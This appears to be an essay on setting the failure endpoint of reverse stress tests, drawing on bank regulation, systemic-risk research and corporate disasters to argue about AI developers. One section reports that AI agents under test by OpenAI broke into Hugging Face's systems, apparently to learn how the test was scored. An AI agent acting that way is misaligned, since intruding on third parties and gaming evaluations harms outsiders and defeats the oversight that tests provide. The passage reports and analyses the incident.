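# Defining failure in a reverse stress test when the harm falls outside the firm

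## How a reverse stress test works and what banks count as failure

In a reverse stress test, an organisation assumes that a bad outcome has happened and works backward to the events that could have caused it. Banks and insurers are the main users. Regulators began to require these tests after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when large banks failed because of combinations of events that their ordinary stress tests had left out.

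Whoever runs a reverse stress test must first choose its endpoint, the outcome the test assumes. Banks use a firm-centred endpoint, which describes harm to the bank itself, such as losing a set amount of capital or having nobody willing to trade with it. Such an endpoint is awkward for a company whose worst accidents would harm other people. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) could contribute to catastrophic and irreversible harm to the public and still be in business afterwards, perhaps at a profit. A test that started from the developer's insolvency could miss that case. The alternative is an external endpoint, which describes harm to people or institutions outside the firm. Researchers have published little on how to choose one for an AI developer, so most of the usable experience comes from other fields, much of it from banking.

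### Running the test backward

An ordinary stress test works forward from a scenario, such as a recession in which unemployment rises by four percentage points and house prices fall by a fifth. The bank calculates what the recession would do to its loans, income and capital. A bank that passes learns that it can survive that recession, but much less about whether it could survive others.

In a reverse stress test, the bank specifies the damage first and then looks for scenarios that would cause it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, gave an example in its May 2009 *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision*. Before the crisis, a bank with large holdings of complex structured credit products (securities built out of bundles of loans) could have asked what would cause a broad fall in their value. It could then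 have checked whether its hedges would still work if the market had few buyers and the firms on the other side of the hedges were weakened. The Committee said most senior managers had seen little value in such an analysis because the event looked so remote.

The first of the test's four steps is to set the endpoint. *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011) collects the answers that the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated British finance until 2013, gave at question-and-answer sessions for firms in 2010. A firm could start from a cause of failure (other market participants notice that it has lent too much to a risky sector), a consequence (they refuse to deal with it except on ruinous terms, or at all) or an impact (it can write no new business and its revenue dries up). Real failures run in that order, but the test could begin at any of the three.

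The firm then works backward to find scenarios that would cause it to fail. The FSA told firms to start with a wide set of scenarios and narrow it down. A scenario qualified only if the firm still failed after doing everything it could currently do to save itself, so a crisis that a quick sale of assets would resolve did not count. Firms had to look three to five years ahead and consider slow failures as well as fast ones, such as the discovery of a large internal fraud. Excessive caution was also an acceptable cause, since a firm that takes too little risk can lose its business to competitors.

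The third step is to judge plausibility. Almost any bank fails under extreme enough assumptions, so a board learns nothing from the mere existence of a fatal scenario. The FSA wanted the scenarios that were most likely given that the business had failed, even if they were unlikely overall. Firms could rank these scenarios without assigning probabilities to them. That seems right, since the Basel Committee had concluded from the crisis that advance estimates of such probabilities are unreliable. The statistical relationships behind them tend to break down under stress.

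Finally, the firm decides how to respond. It can strengthen the emergency actions that proved too weak, or prepare new ones, until the same events would no longer cause it to fail.

### The search as a formula

For a firm with enough data, the search and the judgement of plausibility merge into one optimisation problem:

$$s^{*} = \underset{s \in S}{\arg\max}\; f(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(s) \geq K$$

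Here $s$ is a scenario, written as a list of numbers, one for each risk factor, such as the change in unemployment or interest rates. $S$ is the set of all scenarios the firm is willing to consider. $f(s)$ is the scenario's probability density, which measures how likely it is relative to the others under the firm's statistical model. $L(s)$ is the loss the firm would suffer if $s$ happened, and $K$ is the endpoint, the loss that counts as failure. "Arg max" means the scenario at which $f$ is highest, so $s^{*}$ is the most probable scenario among those bad enough to count as failure.

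Zhou and Nolde (2024), in *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, look for the most likely values of the risk factors given that the loss has reached the threshold. This slightly different formulation gives the same answer. Conditioning on failure divides $f(s)$ by the overall probability of a loss of at least $K$, which is the same for every qualifying scenario and so doesn't change which one is most likely.

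In an invented example, a bank faces two independent risks, unemployment and property prices. Both follow a normal distribution, and the bank measures each in standard deviations from its expected value. One standard deviation of extra unemployment costs the bank €3 million, one standard deviation of falling property prices costs €4 million, and the bank fails at a loss of €10 million. Unemployment alone would have to rise by 3.3 standard deviations to cause failure, and property prices alone would have to fall by 2.5. The most probable route to failure combines a rise in unemployment of 1.2 standard deviations with a fall in property prices of 1.6. Neither move is especially rare by itself, and a bank that tested its risks one at a time would miss the combination.

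A reverse stress test can use a measure of damage other than the loss. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, use the CET1 ratio, which is a bank's highest-quality capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets (assets that count for more the riskier they are). They look for the most probable scenario that pushes this ratio down to a floor. In their model, a geopolitical shock raises each borrower's chance of default and the share of each loan that the bank fails to recover after a default. The resulting losses reduce capital. The same deterioration also makes the remaining loans riskier, which increases risk-weighted assets and lowers the ratio further.

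If the risk factors follow a normal distribution, the most probable failure is the one nearest to present conditions, provided the distance accounts for how much the factors usually vary and how far they move together. Hurlin and colleagues convert this distance into a plausibility score, the probability of a joint shock at least as extreme as the one found. The score is useful for comparing scenarios, but it is not the probability that the bank fails. In the invented example, the score is about 13.5% and the probability of failure is about 2.3%, so a board that confused the two would overestimate the risk of failure about sixfold.

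A more serious weakness is that the formula returns only one scenario. Zhou and Nolde studied a bank's real currency portfolios with daily data from August 2008 to June 2020. In one portfolio of five currencies, large losses sometimes went with high values of the Canadian and Australian dollar factors and sometimes with low ones. The second pattern occurred mostly from December 2015 to February 2016 and again from March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Two patterns of loss can give the probability density two peaks, and the formula finds only the higher one. Zhou and Nolde therefore split the data by pattern and search each part separately. Hurlin and colleagues instead keep every failure scenario that is nearly as likely as the most likely one, even if it involves very different events.

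This mathematics does not help choose $K$. The firm or its supervisor has to set that endpoint, and regulators have set rather different ones.

### What the rules count as failure

The FSA published its final rules in December 2009. According to Hamilton (2010), the rules treated a firm's business model as unviable when risks materialised and the market lost confidence in the firm. Others would then refuse to trade with it or provide it with capital, possibly long before its regulatory capital ran out. Most firms had until 14 December 2010 to prepare, and investment firms within the scope of the rules had until 28 March 2011.

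Within that definition, the FSA left each firm to decide what would count as its own failure. Insurers asked whether unviability meant insolvency or closing to new customers. The FSA replied that any circumstances leading to a loss of market confidence would qualify, and that an adverse audit opinion or the withdrawal of a firm's licence might start an unstoppable decline towards that point. The FSA wanted firms to manage their own risks better, and expected this to benefit consumers and financial stability too. It did not intend to set extra capital requirements directly from the test results.

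The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which took over the supervision of British banks and insurers in 2013, kept most of this. The binding rule for banks, in the *Reverse Stress Testing* chapter of the PRA's rulebook, requires a firm to test its business plan "to failure". The firm must identify a range of circumstances that would make the plan unviable and assess how likely they are. Its senior management or governing body must review and approve the test at least once a year. The accompanying guidance, *Reverse stress testing* (2015), defines business plan failure, or non-viability, as the point at which the market loses confidence in the firm and the firm can no longer carry on its activities as a result. The PRA's examples are a substantial share of counterparties wanting to end their contracts, or existing shareholders being unwilling to put in new capital.

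The firm must then adopt measures to prevent or reduce the risk of failure if that risk is unacceptably high relative to its own risk appetite. Under the guidance, the measures should be realistic given the time the firm would have to react, and the firm should consider changing its business plan. A firm with a strong appetite for risk could presumably accept a fairly high chance of its own collapse and owe nothing further under this rule. Under an older chapter descended from the FSA's handbook, the PRA's *Reverse stress testing* chapter SYSC 20, the regulator could order specific measures if the firm's own were insufficient and its failure would pose an unacceptable risk to the regulator's statutory objectives. The public interest mattered under that provision only when the firm's failure would threaten it.

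Under the Basel Committee's 2009 text, a reverse stress test could start from a breach of regulatory capital ratios, from illiquidity (the bank cannot find the cash to pay what it owes now) or from insolvency (its debts exceed its assets). These outcomes differ greatly in severity, since a bank can breach a regulatory ratio while it is still solvent and paying everyone on time. The Committee wanted some scenarios to be extreme enough to make the whole firm insolvent. It especially recommended the method for business lines where the usual models showed an exceptionally good return for the risk, and for new products that had never been through severe strain. The board was supposed to use the results in its decisions, and supervisors were to demand corrective action if a bank ignored them. The Committee's *Stress testing principles* (2018) has since replaced the 2009 text.

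In the European Union, the European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Guidelines on stress testing* (2018) define a reverse stress test as one that starts from a pre-defined outcome. Their examples are the business model becoming unviable and the bank being "failing or likely to fail", a legal status under EU law that allows authorities to restructure the bank or wind it down. After the test, the bank should decide which actions it would take and when, and align its risk appetite with the risks the test uncovered.

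The FSA and the PRA both explicitly said that a firm can fail while it still has financial resources left. Hurlin and colleagues remark that supervisors' definitions of bank failure are inherently based on capital. That is wrong, or at least too narrow, as a description of the British rules, but it fits the most recent large European exercise much better.

### The European Central Bank's exercise of 2026

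The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and in 2026 it had 110 of them carry out a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk. Every bank received the same endpoint, a fall of at least 300 basis points in its CET1 ratio. One hundred basis points are one percentage point, so a bank that starts at 15% has to find events that would take it down to 12% or lower. (Hurlin and colleagues, who built their model with this exercise in mind, multiply the starting ratio by 0.97 instead. For the same bank that gives 14.55%, a far milder test.)

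The figure of 300 basis points is based on losses in past crises, not on a study of the point at which banks collapse. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) uses data from the past 15 to 20 years, including the global financial crisis and the euro area's sovereign debt crisis. In years when a national banking sector in the EU lost capital, the median loss was around 225 to 250 basis points. The ECB set its figure somewhat higher and called it conservative but not excessively severe. About a fifth of the banks chose a higher target.

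Each bank then designed its own scenario, but it could not assume any government help beyond measures already approved, because the ECB held that prudent risk management should not count on extraordinary support. Central banks could still change interest rates in the scenario. If a bank could assume a government rescue of its borrowers, taxpayers would absorb part of the loss before it reached the bank's accounts, and the test would not count it.

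The ECB also departed from the formula by asking each bank for the scenario most relevant and material to that bank, and expressly not for the most likely one. How often banks chose an event is therefore not a forecast. The most common triggers included military conflict, disrupted supply chains and energy supplies, economic sanctions and cyberattacks. About a quarter of the banks mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including a closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Others described an escalation of the war in Ukraine, trade disruption between China and the United States, or tensions over Taiwan.

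The causes of the capital losses in these scenarios were fairly ordinary. Some banks described a recession and others stagflation, in which prices rise while the economy stalls. In both cases, much of the damage came from loans that borrowers could not repay or from lower interest income. Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose their 300 basis points. The ECB pointed out that a bank that needs an implausibly severe shock may have a low-risk business, or it may have a model that barely responds to worsening conditions. The second would be worrying, but the size of the shock alone does not show which explanation is correct.

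The ECB asked the banks to list the operational disruptions that their scenario could cause, although these did not count towards the capital target. Of the 110 banks, 86 named cyberattacks, and 57 ranked them first. Several of the remaining 24 had included cyberattacks in their scenarios, but as attacks on critical infrastructure outside the bank, and their figures showed the effects mainly as credit risk. An attack that cut off a region's electricity would appear in such a calculation as borrowers falling behind on their loans. This is a sensible way to measure the bank's exposure, but it leaves out much of what happened to the region.

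At the ECB's endpoint, the bank has lost capital but is still operating. The bank that has dropped from 15% to 12% remains far above the basic regulatory minimum of 4.5%, although further buffers come on top of that minimum. Liquidity also held up in the banks' scenarios. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it would expect to lose over a month of stress, and the rules require at least 100%. The median fell from 186% to 163% over a year. Some of these projections may be too optimistic, since the ECB criticised several banks for projecting hardly any strain on liquidity after such a heavy loss of capital. But the banks in these scenarios went on lending and could still take steps to recover part of what they had lost, and none had to reach what the PRA would call business plan failure.

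The ECB wanted to test how well banks can trace a geopolitical shock through their own books, and to push them to do it better. A common, moderately severe target suits that aim. Because all 110 banks had to explain the same amount of damage, supervisors could see whose models were crude and whose scenarios did not match the bank's actual loans. Such weaknesses can influence the capital requirement that supervisors set for an individual bank. But supervisors learn little from the exercise about what would make a given bank fail, because a fall of three percentage points uses up much more of the spare capital at a weakly capitalized bank than at a strong one. A supervisor who cared more about that could set the endpoint at the regulatory minimum plus buffers, and each bank's capital ratio would then have to fall by a different amount to reach it. Hurlin and colleagues, who also describe this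 option, think the choice between the two thresholds depends on the purpose of the exercise. Both thresholds measure the bank's own capital, so harm to anyone else affects the result only to the extent that it reduces that capital or raises the bank's risk-weighted assets.

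## When a firm's failure tracks harm to others and when it does not

A test that counts only the firm's own losses is more defensible than it sounds when the firm is a bank, because much of the harm a bank can do to the public results from its failure. Depositors lose money or have to wait for a deposit insurer to pay them, payments stop going through, and businesses lose credit they were counting on. A supervisor who keeps the bank viable prevents most of this, even if nobody at the bank considers the public. Non-viability therefore works as a surrogate endpoint, a measurable event that stands in for the harm that matters because it usually comes first.

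The same link underlies the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the international standard for identifying banks whose collapse would damage the world economy. Supervisors assume that a bank has failed and score how much damage would follow, regardless of how likely the failure is. Five categories each make up 20% of the score: the bank's size, its business across borders, its connections to other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, and its complexity. A bank's score on each indicator is its share of the total for a large sample of banks, in basis points, so a bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. A bank whose average over the five categories exceeds 130 counts as globally systemically important and must hold extra capital, and the requirement rises at higher scores.

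This method is sensible if banks harm outsiders mainly by failing. It does not count the harm done by a bank that cheats its customers for years and stays profitable.

Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, wrote the harm down as an equation, and their version suggests that the failure of a single bank is not quite the right event to look at. In slightly simplified form:

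$$\text{cost to the economy} = e \cdot \max(0,\; zA - W)$$

$A$ is the total assets of all banks, and $W$ is their total capital. $z$ is the fraction of assets that the banks together need as capital to keep lending normally, and $e$ is the damage done by each euro of missing capital. This damage is an externality, meaning that those who cause it impose it on others and do not pay for it. A bank's shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so the bank has little reason to consider damage beyond that amount when deciding how much risk to take.

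Suppose ten banks each have assets of €100 billion and capital of €10 billion, and each needs capital of 8% of its assets, or €80 billion in total. If one bank loses all its capital, the ten still have €90 billion, and the equation gives a cost of zero. If all ten lose €3 billion each, none of them fails, but together they are €10 billion short, and the economy suffers from reduced lending and forced sales of assets. Acharya and colleagues give Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995, as a real example of a harmless failure. The Dutch bank ING bought it and took over its liabilities, and the financial system kept working. Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, when the whole system was short of capital, and the consequences were much worse.

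The €3 billion in the invented example is 3% of each bank's assets, which equals the loss the ECB prescribed in 2026 if all those assets carry full risk weight. Euro area banks start with more capital than the ten in the example, so the ECB's scenarios need not end in a capital shortage. But a loss that every bank survives can still harm everyone else if all the banks suffer it together.

To assign each bank its share, Acharya and colleagues define its systemic expected shortfall:

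$$SES_i = E\left[\, z a_i - w_i \mid W < zA \,\right]$$

Here $a_i$ is the bank's assets and $w_i$ its capital, so the formula gives the bank's expected capital shortfall when the banks as a group are short of capital. In the example, it is €1 billion for each bank. A regulator could tax each bank in proportion to this shortfall, multiplied by the probability of a crisis and the damage per missing euro, which would give the bank a financial reason to take the externality into account.

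Acharya and colleagues tested the idea on 102 American financial firms, each worth more than $5 billion in June 2007. Over the next year and a half, these firms lost 46% of their market value on average. A firm's average loss on its own worst days in the year before the crisis explained none of the variation in how badly it then did. Its average loss on the *market's* worst days helped predict this, and its leverage (assets relative to equity) helped considerably more. Bear Stearns, the first of the large firms to effectively fail, had the highest leverage of the 102 and the third-highest losses on the market's worst days. The test still measured the outcome by each firm's own share price, and the link from there to harm in the wider economy is an assumption of the model.

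### Harm that a surviving bank passes on

The ECB asked the banks in its 2026 exercise what they would do to limit the damage from their scenarios. Half of them would reduce or stop new business, and 47% would tighten their lending criteria. Both measures protect the bank's capital ratio, since a bank that lends less has fewer risky assets, but they shift part of the damage to the businesses and households that can no longer borrow. Thirty-nine percent would change the interest rates on deposits or loans, presumably in the bank's favour. Other measures would leave the cost with the owners, as 59% of the banks would cut or suspend dividends and 22% would raise new capital.

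The ECB worried that banks might not be able to restore their capital because many were planning the same actions, which would work less well if they all took them at once. Borrowers have a related problem. A company that one bank turns away can normally try another, but this doesn't help much if the other bank has also stopped taking new business.

These are percentages of banks, not of loans, so they don't measure how much credit would disappear. Most of the banks projected much slower balance-sheet growth than in their normal plans, and only some projected an actual decline. Most did not assume that balance sheets would shrink on a large scale across the sector. The ECB thought several banks were too optimistic about how much they could keep growing in a crisis, so the actual contraction might be larger than projected.

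Withdrawing credit can be one of a bank's rescue measures. The FSA counted only scenarios that defeated the firm's own rescue measures, so a recession that a bank could survive by cutting off its borrowers did not count, even though cutting them off would leave them worse off.

### Four combinations of failure and harm

Whether a firm fails is a separate question from whether others suffer. It is easy to imagine an AI developer either failing or surviving, with or without harm to others.

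| | Others suffer serious harm | Others suffer little harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer fails** | A developer runs out of money and shuts down its models. Hospitals, banks and utilities that depend on them lose the service overnight. | A developer borrows too much to build data centres and goes bankrupt. Its customers switch to a competitor within weeks. |
| **The developer survives** | A terrorist group uses a model to help it make a biological weapon. The developer settles the lawsuits and stays in business. In another version, its models make cyberattacks cheap, and it earns more by selling tools to defend against them. | A faulty update makes a model unreliable for a day. The developer refunds its customers. |

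A developer whose shutdown would cut off hospitals is in much the same position as a large bank, because its failure would harm the people who depend on it. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, warns that a small number of AI providers can become single points of failure. Non-viability is a good endpoint for this danger, because a test that looks for ways the developer could collapse will find the events that would disconnect its users.

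The bankrupt developer with the unused data centres is the AI counterpart of Barings. Its investors and employees would want to know about the risk, and a firm-centred test would identify it, but the public has little reason to care.

The terrorist attack is the problem case, because a developer that expects to survive it has no reason to list it as a failure. If the developer profits, the search described in the previous section excludes the attack, because a profit is a negative loss and cannot reach the threshold $K$, however low the firm sets it.

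A disaster can raise a firm's share price even when the firm has to pay for the damage. Van Gulijk and Ale's *Bankruptcy by catastrophes for major multi-nationals* cites a study of the 1989 earthquake in California, after which insurers' share prices rose. More people wanted insurance, and investors expected the extra sales to outweigh the claims. The insurers had not caused the earthquake, so they lacked the conflict of interest that a developer would have if it sold both the dangerous model and the protection against it.

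The more often companies survive the disasters they cause, the more a firm-centred test misses. Evidence on this from other industries spans several decades and mostly concerns share prices.

### What disasters cost shareholders

In *Corporate Catastrophes, Stock Returns, and Trading Volume*, Knight and Pretty (1999) followed the shares of companies through 15 major catastrophes. Insurance against the catastrophe had little influence on how the shares performed afterwards. Investors seemed to use the event to reassess management, and their opinion could rise or fall.

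Diamond, in *Insurance not the disaster cure-all*, gives figures from an Oxford briefing on this research for two groups of companies, "recoverers" and "non-recoverers". The recoverers lost about 5% of their value at first, but by the fiftieth trading day they were worth 5% more than before the catastrophe. The non-recoverers lost 11% at first and almost 15% over the following year. Diamond worked for Sedgwick, an insurance broker that also sold risk management advice and had commissioned research from Knight and Pretty. According to Kippenberger (1999), in *Measuring the effect*, companies were more likely to be non-recoverers if many people had died and if management seemed responsible for the accident or for safety lapses.

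Knight's firm, Oxford Metrica, repeated the exercise for events from 2000 to 2004 that killed many people or could have. Its 2005 briefing, *Protecting Value in the Face of Mass Fatality Events*, reported a gap of 50% between recoverers and non-recoverers after one year, compared with 25% for corporate crises in general. The briefing attributes the difference to how well managers handled the disaster.

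That gap is much less impressive than it looks, because if researchers sort companies by how their shares did, the winners will have done better than the losers whatever the cause. Suppose a group of shares has yearly returns that, after subtracting the movement of the market, are random with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 30%. The shares with positive returns will beat those with negative returns by about 48 percentage points, even with no disaster and no difference in management. The briefing also reports that airlines that hired Kenyon, a company that specialises in the aftermath of mass-fatality disasters, outperformed the others by 40%, but the comparison included only twelve airlines and Kenyon had supported the research. These objections don't affect the simpler observation that a substantial number of companies came out of a deadly disaster with their share price intact.

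A study by Capelle-Blancard and Laguna (2010), in *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?*, is on firmer ground. They searched newspapers for explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005 and found about 200. Two-thirds of these dropped out because no publicly traded company was involved, which left 64 accidents at 38 companies. For each accident they calculated an abnormal return, the part of the day's share price movement that the general market cannot explain:

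$$AR_{t} = R_{t} - (\alpha + \beta R_{m,t})$$

$R_t$ is the return on the company's shares on day $t$ and $R_{m,t}$ is the return on the market. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the share normally behaves, and the researchers estimated them from the period between 190 and 10 days before the accident. If a share normally rises and falls exactly with the market but drops by 3% on a day when the market drops by 1%, its abnormal return is −2%.

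On average, the companies lost about 1.3% of their value, or $306 million, over the first two days. Three-quarters of the accidents had negative abnormal returns, but only ten were large enough to distinguish from noise in the company's share price. Each death or serious injury was associated with an additional loss of about $164 million, and a release of toxic chemicals with an additional loss of about $1 billion, with an uncertainty range of $190 million to $1.82 billion. Over six months, a toxic release cost shareholders a further 12%.

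Shareholders lose more when outsiders suffer more. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna mention a long-standing hope that the threat of such losses can supplement safety regulation, and *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility*, a later study of chemical accidents, makes a similar argument. If losses kept rising at the same rate in larger disasters, a company worth $111 billion would lose all its value after about 680 casualties. That would strongly support the use of firm-centred endpoints, because any real catastrophe would also destroy the firm that caused it.

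The loss in market value does not keep rising at the same rate as casualties increase. The accidents in the sample had 2.6 deaths and serious injuries on average. In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, that belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The state government counted 3,787 deaths, and other estimates are much higher. Van Gulijk and Ale put the loss in Union Carbide's market value at about $1.8 billion, or less than half a million dollars per death by the state's count. Inflation explains only a small part of the difference from $164 million. Marcus, Bromiley and Goodman found that the shares began to rebound within 90 trading days, largely because the company was undervalued by then.

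Estimates for a single disaster can also disagree. In 1989 the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and caused one of the worst oil spills in American history. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna cite an abnormal loss of 12% for Exxon's shareholders in the first month. Van Gulijk and Ale cite a different study, which found no significant effect and concluded that investors needed about two weeks to work out that Exxon could afford the damage. A result for one company depends heavily on the period the researcher chooses and on how they define the share's normal behaviour, so the average over 64 accidents is more reliable than any of these individual figures.

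### Bhopal, Deepwater Horizon and the PG&E fires

Share prices reflect the losses investors expect, not whether the company will fail. Well-known disasters show that the harm done, the amount the company pays and whether it survives can be only loosely related. Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig working for BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Equipment belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, started several deadly wildfires.

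| Disaster | Harm to others | What the company paid | What happened to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, 1984 | At least 3,787 deaths and several hundred thousand injuries | $470 million in a 1989 settlement; about $1.3 billion in total, as van Gulijk and Ale estimate | Union Carbide remained independent until Dow Chemical bought it in 2001 |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 workers killed; a huge oil spill | $40.9 billion in costs in 2010 alone | BP's shares fell by more than half, then partly recovered |
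| PG&E fires, 2015–2018 | 85 deaths in the 2018 Camp Fire alone; most of the town of Paradise destroyed | $25.5 billion in settlements, part of it in PG&E's own shares | Bankrupt from January 2019 to July 2020, but supplied electricity and gas throughout |

Bhopal killed by far the most people, yet it cost the company by far the least. BP paid about thirty times as much for a disaster that killed 11 people and badly damaged an American coastline. The amount a company pays seems to depend partly on the size of the harm, but also a great deal on where the victims live, which courts hear their claims and whether a wealthy government is among the claimants.

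The companies' fates don't follow the number of deaths either. Van Gulijk and Ale contrast BP, which survived, with Union Carbide, which Dow took over. But the takeover came more than sixteen years after the gas release, and healthy companies can also be attractive purchases, so it is weak evidence that Bhopal destroyed Union Carbide. BP probably came closer to failing. Its shares fell for three months while oil flowed into the sea and the news got worse, and they stabilised at 23% below their earlier value once BP had capped the well.

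Only PG&E became insolvent. Its managers could have identified wildfires as a possible cause of failure with an ordinary firm-centred test if they had taken the possible claims seriously. Even then, whether the outcome counted as failure would depend on the endpoint they picked. The Basel Committee's 2009 text would count PG&E's bankruptcy as failure, but the company never stopped supplying its customers, so it did not become non-viable as the PRA defines the term.

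Two further accidents in van Gulijk and Ale's paper fit the pattern. In 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. The operator, Occidental Petroleum, saw no significant fall in its share price, although its British branch went out of business. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 170, and BP's shares fell from $63 to $59. Van Gulijk and Ale, both safety researchers, had expected a catastrophe to always provoke a strong market reaction. They concluded that investors rarely punish a company for loss of life as long as somebody has covered the financial cost.

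The paper also suggests that a large oil or chemical company starts to lose market value when the damage reaches about 15% of what the company is worth. The evidence for this threshold is weak because it comes from only four disasters, and two of the company values date from long after the event. Occidental's value is from 2005, seventeen years after Piper Alpha, and Union Carbide's is from a 1999 article about its merger with Dow. If these companies were worth less at the time of the accidents, the damage was proportionally larger than it appears, and the threshold would be higher or there might be no threshold at all.

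These are famous cases rather than a random sample. Researchers rarely study small firms that failed after an accident, and many of those firms never had a share price to study. We therefore can't use the comparison to estimate how often disasters ruin companies. It does show that a company can be responsible for thousands of deaths and continue for many years, which is what matters for the choice of endpoint.

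### OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion

In a far milder case from July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. The harm was nowhere near catastrophic, but it fell on a company that had no part in the test and had to deal with the intrusion.

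OpenAI's business appears, from the outside, to have kept growing. A month after the attack, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August 2026) put annualised revenue above $40 billion. On 29 September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) put it close to $70 billion, but that figure needs some caution because it came from unnamed sources and implies a surprising jump within seven weeks. The same day, *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. Investors had not yet agreed to the new valuation.

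This does not mean that the intrusion helped OpenAI or did no damage. OpenAI also began rolling out a new flagship model in September, and its revenue might have grown even faster without the incident. We cannot calculate an abnormal return because OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. The incident also did the company some harm. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and a US senator opened an investigation in September. Still, investors and customers did not abandon the company. If OpenAI had run a reverse stress test in June with non-viability as the endpoint, it would have had little reason to include an event like this one.

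### Would an AI catastrophe end the developer?

Someone who prefers a firm-centred endpoint could reply that none of these disasters resembles what people fear from advanced AI. Suppose a developer's model had helped to kill a million people. The government might seize the company or its models, prosecutors might charge its executives, and customers and staff might leave before either happened. The worst harm and the developer's failure would then occur together, so a test that started from the failure would also cover the harm.

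This argument is reasonable, and some evidence supports it. Firms in Knight and Pretty's sample were less likely to recover when many people had died and when managers were visibly at fault. The Deepwater Horizon disaster threatened BP's existence. *Respecting the Grey Swan*, a later study by Pretty, found that more than 10% of reputation crises destroyed over half of the company's shareholder value. Investors also react to the regulation they expect after a disaster. Van Gulijk and Ale cite research on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which all American power companies that owned reactors lost about 10% of their value. Investors expected new safety rules to make nuclear power more expensive. A government frightened by an AI catastrophe could go much further and close down both the developer and its competitors.

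Governments sometimes keep a company going because they need what it provides. California could not shut down PG&E, whatever it thought of the management. If hospitals, government departments and armed forces came to depend on a developer's models, officials might replace its executives and owners and leave the rest of the company running. Whether the firm had then failed would depend on the definition of failure.

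The historical record doesn't show whether a catastrophe would ruin the AI developer that caused it. Bhopal is about the worst single-company disaster that researchers have studied, and an AI catastrophe could be hundreds of times worse. Oxford Metrica's sample does include 234,339 deaths, but nearly all of those come from the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which no company caused. The companies in these studies also differ from AI developers. Most were large, old and diversified, with steady demand for oil or chemicals, while a developer that loses its customers' trust may have nothing else to sell. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that killing thousands of people reliably ruins a company, but there is no data on what happens to a company after it causes a million deaths.

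Even if every AI catastrophe would put the developer responsible out of business, a reverse stress test that starts from non-viability would still be likely to miss such a catastrophe, because the firm is supposed to look for the most plausible ways to fail. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of failing next year for ordinary reasons, such as running out of cash, and a 0.1% chance of failing because it causes a catastrophe, such as a pandemic. The catastrophe then accounts for only about one-fiftieth of its total chance of failure. A list ranked by plausibility would start with expensive data centres, price competition and departing investors, and the board might well stop reading before it reached the pandemic. The board could insist on including the pandemic anyway, but it would then be selecting scenarios by the harm to outsiders, which in effect means adopting an external endpoint.

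The order of events also differs from banking. A bank usually fails before the public suffers, so preventing its failure protects the public too. In an AI catastrophe, the public would suffer first, and the developer would fail, if at all, as a result. Measures that save the developer at that stage do nothing for the victims. Oxford Metrica advised companies to protect their value after a disaster with strong leadership, honest communication and specialist help. That may be good advice, and the families of the dead might appreciate it, but a developer that prepared this way could decide that it would now survive the catastrophe and remove it from its list of failures, even though just as many people would die.

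## Whether liability and insurance can bring the harm back to the firm

A government could keep the firm-centred endpoint and change who pays for the harm. If a developer owed its victims the full cost of a catastrophe, it would become the developer's own loss, and the reverse stress test that banks already use would find it. The idea has political support in the United States. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, describes the Trump administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety, and expects conflicts over who will pay. Whether the idea could work depends on how much of the harm the developer can be held liable for and how much it can pay.

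### A loss formula and three invented scenarios

For any scenario, the firm's loss is roughly

$$L = \min(E,\; D + aH - G)$$

$E$ is the firm's equity, the part of its value that belongs to the shareholders and the most they can lose. $D$ is the direct loss, such as money sunk into a failed investment. $H$ is the harm to outsiders, and $a$ is the share of it that the firm pays through lawsuits, settlements and fines. $G$ is anything the firm gains from the event.

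In an invented example, a developer has equity of $100 billion and pays 3% of any harm it causes. The endpoint of its reverse stress test is the loss of all its equity. In scenario A, investors withdraw and the developer's data centres lose most of their value. In scenario B, criminals use its model for a wave of cyberattacks, and the developer earns an extra $10 billion selling defensive tools. In scenario C, somebody uses the model to start a pandemic.

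| | A: funding crisis | B: cyberattacks | C: pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Direct loss ($D$) | $120 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Harm to outsiders ($H$) | $0.5 billion | $2 trillion | $50 trillion |
| Harm charged to the firm ($aH$) | $0.015 billion | $60 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Gain ($G$) | 0 | $10 billion | 0 |
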